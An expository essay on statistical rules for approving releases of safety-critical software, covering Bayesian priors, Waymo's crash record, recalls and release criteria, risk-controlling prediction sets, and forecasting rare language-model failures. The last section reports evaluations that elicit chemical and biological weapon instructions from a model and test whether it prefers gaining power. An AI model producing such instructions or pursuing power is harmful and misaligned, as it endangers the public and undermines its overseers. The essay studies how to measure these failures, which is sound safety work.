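Suppose a team has built k similar products, all free of faults, and the assessor began with no idea what share of the team's products would be fault-free. The probability that the next one is free of faults is then (k + 1)/(k + 2). The assessor would need eight fault-free predecessors to be 90% confident that the new product has no faults, and 98 to be 99% confident. Even this calculation is optimistic, because nobody can be sure that the earlier products had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest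 treating them as having a pfd close to zero instead, and applying that weaker claim to the new product.

The case for using an old system's evidence to support a new one is stronger when the new system does the same job in the same plant. Regulators already reason this way. French law requires that a change to a railway leave it at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an assessor can conclude from a stated confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.

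Confidence in an old system justifies very little confidence in a new one that has not been tested. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻³ and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. In the worst case, the new system's average pfd is 0.11, because the remaining doubt includes the possibility that it always fails. Tests quickly rule this out, but how much more they help depends on whether the old system may have been free of faults.

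| Belief that the old system has no faults | Worst average pfd of the new system after 1,000 failure-free tests | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 50% | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first row, the average never falls below 10⁻³, the bound on the old system, because the assessor has no evidence that the old system was better than its bound or that the new system is better than the old one. In the other rows, some of the assessor's confidence that the old system had no faults also applies to the new one. If there is a 50% probability that the old system had no faults and a 90% probability that the new one is no worse, then both are true with a probability of at least 40%, and in that case the new system has no faults either. These are averages, so a release rule based on a 99% bound would need more tests.

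Littlewood and colleagues prove that if an assessor is certain only that the new system is no worse than the old one, giving it the same prior is too optimistic. Part of the old system's distribution lies at high pfds, which a run of successes soon rules out. But the new system's pfd might be slightly lower than these, low enough to pass the tests and still high enough to cause harm later. In the paper's example, the old system has an average pfd of 10⁻³. After 10,000 failure-free tests of the new one, the old distribution gives an average of 8 × 10⁻⁵, while the worst case is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. After 100,000 such tests, the worst case is three times the figure from the old distribution.

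Even a small doubt about whether the new system is as good as the old one limits what testing can show. With a similar distribution for the old system and 90% confidence that the new one is no worse, the worst-case average never falls below about 10⁻⁴, however many tests succeed. At 99% confidence, the limit is 10⁻⁵. Small, well-understood changes make it easier to argue that nothing got worse, so they let a developer reuse more of the old system's evidence than a complete rewrite would, even if the rewrite is better software.

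### How much of the work the prior does

For very low thresholds, these methods get a low bound by assuming most of it. At a target of 10⁻⁴, a 90% belief gives odds of 9 to 1, and 24,000 tests multiply those odds by 11. At a target of 10⁻⁹, the same tests multiply the odds by 1.00002. An assessor who wants 99% confidence in 10⁻⁹ therefore has to be 99% sure beforehand that the program has no faults, which by the calculation above would take a record of 98 flawless predecessors.

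A wrong belief also matters at moderate thresholds. Suppose an assessor claims a 90% belief where the evidence justifies only 50%, and approves the program after 24,000 successes. The justified odds are 11 to 1 instead of 99 to 1, so the doubt is about 8% instead of 1%. Because a developer has an incentive to claim the higher figure, the assessor should be independent of the developer and fix the belief before the tests, as a regulator fixes the threshold.

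Strigini and Povyakalo's main defence is that every Bayesian assessment has this problem, and that their method makes it visible. They compare it with a prior that seems cautious, in which every pfd is equally likely if the program has faults. A faulty program would then fail on half of all demands on average, so a short run of successes almost rules out faults. With a 90% belief in no faults and 1,000 successful demands, this prior puts the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 at about 0.006%. The worst case across all priors with the same 90% belief is 2.6%, nearly 500 times higher. Anyone who claims the lower figure has to defend the choice of prior, because the tests and the belief in fault-freeness alone do not support it.

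They also note that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Software assessors see few products and almost never learn a product's true pfd, which is a good reason not to ask them for a complete prior. But the same problem affects their estimates of the probability that a program is fault-free. An assessor who said 90% may never find out whether it should have been 60%, because a program with a rare fault can run for decades without failing, just as a fault-free one can.

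The best evidence would be data on how often programs developed in a certain way turn out to have dangerous faults. Rushby and colleagues proposed an experiment to test the theory that following a standard justifies confidence that software has no faults, and that this confidence supports predictions that it will run without failure. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and for now they recommend their approach to organisations that collect such data themselves.

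When a prior belief is well supported, the gain can be large. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) see an advantage for automated vehicles if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing begins. Salako and Muhammad cite that work, and research by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini on using past safe operation to gain confidence in future safety, as examples of cases where an assessor can justify the prior. They accept that the prior will strongly influence the result whenever the required reliability is very high.

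## How do developers of automated vehicles approve a release?

An automated car has an easier target than a flight control system, but road tests still cannot show before release that it meets the target. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse. They gave every mile the same chance F of a death and applied the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence:

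n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Other questions take longer to answer, while testing for less severe events takes less time.

| What the test should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
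| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

To estimate a rate to within 20%, testers have to observe about 96 events. In the last row, the distance depends on the gap between the human rate H and the vehicle's true rate λ:

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here 1.645 corresponds to a consumer's risk of 5% and 0.842 to a producer's risk of 20%. For a car only 5% better than human drivers, the required distance grows to 215 billion miles. But a car with 80% fewer deaths per mile would have about an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with at most two deaths, which would be enough to show that it is safer than human drivers.

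When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's 55 test vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode. Google's project became Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo said the fleet was already driving more than 4 million miles a week when its total was 170 million, so the total must have passed 275 million in July.

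Driving that many miles is not enough, because the calculation also requires that nobody dies. Waymo reports fatal and serious-injury crashes as one category, and its cars had been in three of them. If one of those was fatal, the required distance would be about 435 million miles. The cars also ran many versions of the software, and a developer can count old miles toward a new version only if it has good reason to think the new version is no worse. Waymo also collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so the company could not have used that evidence to decide whether to start carrying them.

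### A human benchmark for less severe crashes

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a developer can compare injury rates much sooner. The comparison is only as good as the human rate, and Waymo makes several adjustments to it:

- **Reporting.** Operators of automated vehicles have to report even minor crashes, while people often do not call the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that police reports miss 32% of injury crashes, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for that. It has no such estimate for airbag or serious-injury crashes and leaves those rates alone.
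- **Roads.** The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where the robotaxis mostly drive. It leaves out freeways.
- **Location.** Waymo weights the human rate by where in each city its cars drive. The resulting benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would mislead in both cities.
- **Unit.** A crash between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, but a robotaxi's crash usually involves only one from the fleet. The right comparison is therefore crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so an analyst who used the first figure would make a robotaxi fleet look much worse than it is.

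After the correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. The reduction would be about 74% without the correction.

The choice of which human drivers to include in the benchmark matters more. Waymo's includes everyone on the road. That is right for judging how the service changes road safety today, but it sets a lower standard than a careful driver would, as does the EU's indicative figure for automated driving. In simulated tests, Waymo uses a stricter model, a driver who is not impaired and is watching the conflict. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

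A low injury rate is also weaker evidence about deaths than it appears. Three crashes with a serious injury or a death in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles. That count includes every fatal crash, so the bound also applies to fatal crashes, but it is more than twice the national death rate. To claim a lower rate of fatal crashes, a developer has to assume that automated cars' serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than human drivers' are. This is plausible on city streets, because Waymo's cars do not speed or drive drunk. It is less obvious on freeways, where a mistake that would cause only minor damage in town can be fatal.

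### Simulating rare events

Testers who simulated ordinary miles would have to simulate hundreds of millions of them to see a fatal crash. They can instead make dangerous situations common in the simulator and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in real driving and Q(x) the probability that the simulator produces it. F(x) is 1 if the car crashes in that situation and 0 if it does not. After n simulations, the estimated crash probability is

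p̂ = (1/n) · Σ F(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Each crash has weight P/Q, so a crash in a situation that the simulator produces a million times as often as it occurs in real driving counts as a millionth of a crash.

Suppose that on one mile in ten million, a child runs out from behind a parked van at close range, and that the software hits the child in 2% of these cases. The true risk from this situation is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, or one collision in 500 million miles. A tester runs 10,000 simulated miles and puts the running child into half of them. Each collision then has a weight of 10⁻⁷ / 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. The 5,000 cases should produce about 100 collisions, which gives an estimate of

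100 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁹

With 100 collisions, the estimate is accurate to within about 20%. To reach the same accuracy on the road, the car would have to drive about 50 billion miles.

The other 5,000 simulations contain ordinary driving, and if none ends in a crash, they add nothing to the estimate. But 5,000 miles without a crash support only a bound of 6 × 10⁻⁴ per mile, which is 300,000 times the estimated risk from the running child. Importance sampling can therefore give a tight bound on a danger that the testers thought of, but not on one hidden in what they took to be ordinary driving.

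Errors in the simulator do not show up in the margin of error either. If the simulated car brakes better than the real one, and the real one would hit the child in 6% of cases, the estimate is three times too low. Running a million simulations instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin from 20% to 2%, but the estimate would still be wrong. If the simulator assumes that children run out once in ten million miles and the real rate is once in a million, the estimate is ten times too low. If the simulator never produces a situation, the estimate leaves out any crashes that situation would cause.

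Real tests can check some of this. If the real car completed about 150 staged trials with a dummy on a closed course without a collision, that would show at 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 2% of such cases. Developers have to use driving records to measure how often the situation occurs, and one whose fleet drives millions of miles a week can do that far better than one who is just starting.

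Waymo describes a related approach, in which its engineers simulate what the new software would have done in real collisions and near collisions from testing and earlier service. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are strong results for situations in which people fail, but a collection of human crashes does not include those that only an automated car would cause, and several of Waymo's later problems were of that kind.

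### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria to decide whether it is ready, as its employees Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*.

| Criterion | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether analysts have traced hazards to their causes and reduced those above the risk target |
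| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | How the software handles conflicts started by others, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
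| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
| Rules of the road | How often the car obeys the traffic rules that Waymo considers most important |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
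| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly do |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve every risk above "very low" by its deadline |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can detect new risks in service and suspend driving |

Predicted collision risk comes closest to the release rule. The reviewers compare the predicted rate with the human benchmark and consider how confident they are in the difference. They also check whether the new release is worse than earlier ones and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter. For collision avoidance, they score groups of scenarios instead of single ones, and each group has its own minimum score.

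Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* adds that the company applies the same analysis before it makes major software changes, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

At Waymo, each method has an owner, who proposes its targets and writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release. A Safety Board, which approved the targets before the review began, then approves or rejects the release. Waymo's process therefore meets one of the main requirements of the release rule, fixing the targets in advance.

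The Safety Board also decides how the release may be used. It can limit:

- the conditions in which the cars may drive, for example by excluding dense fog;
- how quickly the release spreads through the fleet and from city to city;
- the total number of miles the fleet may drive;
- how those miles are divided among cities, so that places Waymo knows less well get fewer.

A mileage limit reduces the harm if a prediction is wrong. Suppose the reviewers can only show that a release has at most 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about the human rate. They should expect at most 0.2 such crashes in a first stage of one million miles, but up to about ten if the whole fleet drove the release for three months at 4 million miles a week. A short first stage is much less useful for finding rare problems, because a problem that arises once in ten million miles has only about a 10% chance of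 appearing in the first million.

### No published thresholds and no single total

Favarò and colleagues give no target values for any of the twelve criteria. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. They also write that a fully quantitative total of the risks from all sources is "not currently achievable". The Safety Board instead forms a qualitative judgement from the twelve results, and no criterion dominates the others. A single event can still block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

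Leaving room for judgement has a statistical justification. If a release had to pass all twelve criteria, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a good release (the producer's risk), and the results were independent, a release good enough to pass them all would be rejected 46% of the time. Developers would then be tempted to loosen every target.

Nobody can calculate the consumer's risk of the whole procedure, because a release that misses one target may still go ahead if the board finds the other results convincing, and outsiders do not know how large a miss the board would accept. A board that decides how large a miss to accept after seeing the results has some of the freedom of a developer who chooses the threshold afterwards. Waymo could reduce this problem without publishing anything, by writing down before each review which targets a release may miss and by how much.

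### How the predictions turned out

Waymo's crash record in service is very good. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided up to June 2026, and the counts in the table are calculated from these figures. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts, which treats the human crash rate as known.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
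|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. A small part of them could come from unmeasured differences between the two groups of drivers, since Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day and its cars do not drive in snowy cities. The reduction is smallest for the crashes a robotaxi can do least to prevent. Injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind fell by 48%, while those at intersections fell by 96%.

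The figures for single cities need more care. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths. But human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same 8.6 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped beforehand.

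Over the same period, Waymo recalled its software several times. The company owns the cars, so each recall consisted of a formal report to NHTSA followed by a software update to the fleet.

| Recall | Vehicles | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a stopped school bus had retracted its stop arm |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down, then drove into standing water on faster roads |
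| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones on freeways and drove through them at speed |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes; did not stay stopped for police hand signals |

In the school bus recall, a new release created a fault that earlier evidence could not have revealed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that change, the software sometimes classified the stopped car as blocking the bus and drove it past the bus. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case came on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Police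 had issued 12 citations by then, and no collision had occurred.

When releases are replaced this quickly, developers can gather little evidence about deaths from each one. The release that corrected the August one came about eleven weeks later. Even at 4 million miles a week, a fleet would drive only 44 million miles in that time. If no deaths occurred in those miles, the upper bound would still be 6.8 deaths per 100 million miles, six times the human rate.

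The update did not end the problem. A letter that NHTSA quoted to Waymo listed 19 incidents in Austin, Texas, and asked the company to stop driving when children travel to and from school. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents there from 12 and 14 January 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

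Construction zones followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records the events from April to June:

1. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway works six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes.
2. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
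3. On 8 June the Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned in November. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November three cars entered an active closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, and that the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt near Burlingame. Later that month it recalled all its driverless cars, which numbered 4,488 according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety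 Recalls On The Same Day*, but it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

Littlewood and Wright give no credit for a repair, which looks sensible here. Both around school buses and in construction zones, Waymo corrected the behaviour, judged the correction good enough to resume or continue driving, and then had the same kind of failure again.

None of this contradicts the crash figures. The cars rarely injure anyone on city streets, and the incidents with buses and closed lanes caused no reported injuries. But the crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it offered no evidence about the roads from which California has now barred the cars. A fleet average also gives little weight to rare situations that could kill several people at once, such as a car driving at speed into a road crew. That is a good reason to have separate criteria for traffic rules and high-severity scenarios,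 as Waymo does. Without published targets, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the August 2025 release met the target for traffic rules and the prediction was wrong, or whether Waymo approved the release even though it missed the target.

Thresholds for particular encounters would be easier to test than a death rate. To show at 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure, drawn from a realistic range of buses, streets and traffic. A developer can simulate that many in a day, and simulation could have exposed the August fault if the encounters had included the bus movements that triggered it.

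In one serious incident, on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. One question for the investigation, suggested by Waymo's own approach, is whether an attentive human driver would have avoided the child.

### Other developers

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in the United States, has published the structure of its safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The structure starts with five claims: that the system is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora divides each claim into smaller ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each of them.

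This structure makes gaps easy to see, because a claim without evidence stands out, but it does not by itself give an upper bound on the risk. A developer could support every claim and still have no estimate of how often its trucks will crash, much as an aircraft manufacturer can meet every objective of DO-178C without estimating a failure rate. Waymo's twelve criteria also form the branches of a safety case, so the two companies differ more in what they have disclosed than in structure. Waymo has described the measures and the people who decide, and it publishes a long crash record.

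### Who should set the threshold

The industry standard ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". By that definition, a company cannot decide alone whether a risk is acceptable. Yet Waymo sets its own targets, and European regulators let manufacturers set the acceptance criteria for automated vehicles, so the company that gains from a release decides how much risk other people should bear.

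Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who rejects probabilistic estimates of safety, has also criticised safety cases, arguing that their writers tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. In Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) mention her criticism and say that publishing the method should counter the belief that safety cases include only favourable information. Waymo also had certified safety experts write its safety case, separately from the people who run the tests, and had another internal reviewer check it for bias.

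These measures should reduce honest mistakes, but everyone involved works for Waymo. They also concern how well the company checks its evidence, whereas the objection is mainly about where it sets the limit. Even an unbiased reviewer can confirm that a release meets a limit that is too lenient. In 2021 Waymo proposed to the US government that regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases, which would leave that problem in place, at least at first.

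Waymo's stronger argument is that a numerical standard set too early could measure the wrong thing. A limit on injuries per mile, for example, would have passed the release that drove past school buses. People also keep dying in crashes with human drivers while deployment is delayed. Waymo cites RAND's modelling, which found that deploying automated vehicles slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that a crash caused by immature technology could provoke a backlash that stops the industry. If early deployment saves lives, that is a reason to loosen the threshold, but not to keep it private.

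The events on California's freeways are the best evidence so far in favor of having an outside judge. Waymo's own process had allowed freeway driving to resume in June, but the DMV looked at the same kind of incident in November and decided otherwise. Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. How much proof is enough depends on what "reliably" means, which the DMV could define in advance by setting a maximum failure rate for each kind of encounter and the confidence with which Waymo must show it.

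## Can the same rule be used for learned and general-purpose AI models?

An automated car recognises cones, police officers and pedestrians mainly with neural networks, which are trained on examples instead of programmed with rules. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) explains that if a network mistakes a cat for a dog, nobody can find and correct a faulty line of code, and some wrong answers will always remain. Developers can retrain the network, but this may also change its answers to other images.

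A nuclear regulator will not license software with a known fault, and that policy would rule out every neural network. The release rule does not depend on that policy, because the developer can plan a test that allows some failures and openly state the acceptable error rate.

### Setting a tumour detector

A network that looks for tumours gives each scan a score, and the hospital's system flags every scan above a cut-off. A lower cut-off misses fewer tumours but raises more false alarms. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, use an upper confidence bound to choose such a setting:

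1. Train the network on one set of data and hold back a separate calibration set.
2. Fix the highest acceptable error rate, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ.
3. For each setting, compute an upper bound on the error rate from the calibration data, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Start from the most cautious setting and loosen it for as long as the bound stays below α.

The table shows an invented example with 1,000 calibration scans that contain a tumour, a limit of 5% on missed tumours and 95% confidence.

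| Cut-off | Tumours missed | Observed miss rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.4 | 35 | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.3% |

The method gives 0.4. A developer who looked only at the observed rate might have chosen 0.5, where the true miss rate could well be above the limit.

A developer can safely try any number of cut-offs on the same data, although choosing a threshold after seeing the results is usually a mistake. The true miss rate can only rise as the cut-off rises, so it reaches the limit at one cut-off. The method can choose a higher cut-off only if the bound computed at that one is too low, which has a probability of at most δ.

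The guarantee holds for any network, however poor, because the method gives a poorer network a more cautious setting. The most cautious setting flags every scan, so it misses nothing. With 1,000 calibration scans and a limit of 0.1%, the method would choose this setting, because even with no misses on those scans the upper bound would be 0.3%. The hospital would then have a safe but useless detector, so someone still has to judge whether the number of false alarms is acceptable.

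The method also works for systems that choose among several answers. In an example with brain scans, Bates and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to missing a stroke and 0.1 to wrongly excluding a normal result. The system lists every diagnosis it cannot safely exclude, and the method makes the list long enough to keep the average loss below the limit.

Some related methods give weaker guarantees. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that *conformal risk control* keeps the error rate below the limit only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes the same point about the usual correction. The true error rate can be above the limit for nearly half of those sets, and a developer has only one, so a release decision needs a stronger guarantee.

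Both versions require the calibration data and the future data to come from the same distribution, though the training data may come from a different one. If the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see younger patients, the guarantee no longer holds, and the system's output won't show this. The guarantee also doesn't cover each group of patients separately. If a detector misses 40% of the tumours on one type of scanner, which produces a tenth of the scans, and 1% on all the others, its overall miss rate is 4.9%.

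### Modelling the operating conditions

Wiesbrock shows why the choice of test data matters, using the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and the developer has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the network's accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have estimated this by weighting their results to match that ratio, but the first tester's margin of error would be about 1.8 times that of a representative sample of the same size, because the estimate relies on only 100 dogs.

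To test whether a driverless train detects obstacles reliably, the tester needs to know how often different kinds of weather, light, track layouts, signals, road crossings and people near the line occur, and how these depend on each other. Just ten features with five values each have nearly ten million combinations. Wiesbrock proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology", a structured description of everything the system can encounter, with probabilities added. The modeller states how common each value is on its own and describes the main dependencies as functions, such as temperature depending on the season. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

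Testers can draw representative cases from this model and calculate how many they need for a given threshold and confidence level. They can also reweight old test results or check whether the training data are balanced. An independent tester can apply the method because it treats the network as a black box.

The bound is then only as accurate as the model of the conditions. Suppose fog occurs on 2% of trips and a person is on the track on one trip in 10,000. If the modeller treats the two as independent, the model predicts both on two trips in a million. If a person is five times as likely to be on the track in fog as on the average trip, perhaps because people cannot see the train, the true figure is one in 100,000, and the tests give the most dangerous combination a fifth of its proper weight. Wiesbrock's approach at least states such assumptions explicitly, so a railway engineer can dispute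 them.

### A billion queries

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or a coding agent, has no fixed task whose conditions a tester could list. It also has a very large number of users. A model that misbehaves once in a million queries will do so about 1,000 times in a billion. The next table applies the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence.

| Test queries without a failure | Upper bound per query | Failures in a billion queries at that bound |
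|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes getting more information from each query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query 999 times and comply on the next attempt. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This may be one in a thousand for one refused query and one in a billion for another, but an ordinary pass or fail result does not show the difference.

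Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the method predicts how high these will be in a larger set. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

ln(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

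Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

The following invented example fits the line to only two points. The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability that they exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
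| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% |

Sending each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have revealed no failures. But the forecast is that a million queries will probably include one that causes a failure about once in every 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write as many as 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking instructions for making it. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets. They also compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

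| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a given probability, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

I calculated these factors from the average errors that Jones and colleagues report on a logarithmic scale, and a few very poor forecasts weigh heavily in those averages. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

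For a release decision, the most serious error is underestimating the risk. The tail method's forecast of the highest probability was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. A developer who compared the forecast directly with a threshold would therefore underestimate the risk in about one case in three. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. Until then, the method gives only a best estimate, as the Space Shuttle's growth model did, so the developer would have to add a margin.

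Most of the experiments measured how likely the model was to produce one particular sentence, because this takes little computation. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 complete answers to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed, for example, a preference for gaining power. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average, though a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does when it is free to act.

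Butler and Finelli also tried extending a fitted line far beyond the data, using debugging records. The forecasts here are more trustworthy because the researchers checked them at up to a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, which nobody can check before release. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend without difficulty, but it would have to hold for queries so rare that none of the experiments contained one.

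### Releasing one answer at a time

A developer can also apply a release rule to each answer instead of the whole model. A coding agent often writes a program, tests it, revises it and repeats the cycle. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, ask when such a system should hand over its current answer. Waiting for a high test score is unsafe, because a system that cannot solve the problem may still get a misleadingly high score in any round. If each round independently has a 5% chance of such a score, the chance of at least one in 20 rounds is 64%.

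Their method has four steps:

1. Before deployment, collect wrong answers that nevertheless received high scores.
2. Compare each new score with this pool. If the pool contains 99 wrong answers and four scored at least as high, the new score has a p-value of (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05.
3. Convert the p-value into a factor whose average is at most 1 if the system cannot solve the problem, and multiply the factors from all rounds so far.
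4. Release the answer when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false release.

One standard way to convert a p-value into a factor that multiplies the evidence is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.05 gives a factor of 2.2, so with α at 5% the system needs four such scores in a row to pass the required 20. A p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.7, which reduces the evidence. As with Wald's score, the product of these factors has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the system can't solve the problem, so the system can check it after every round.

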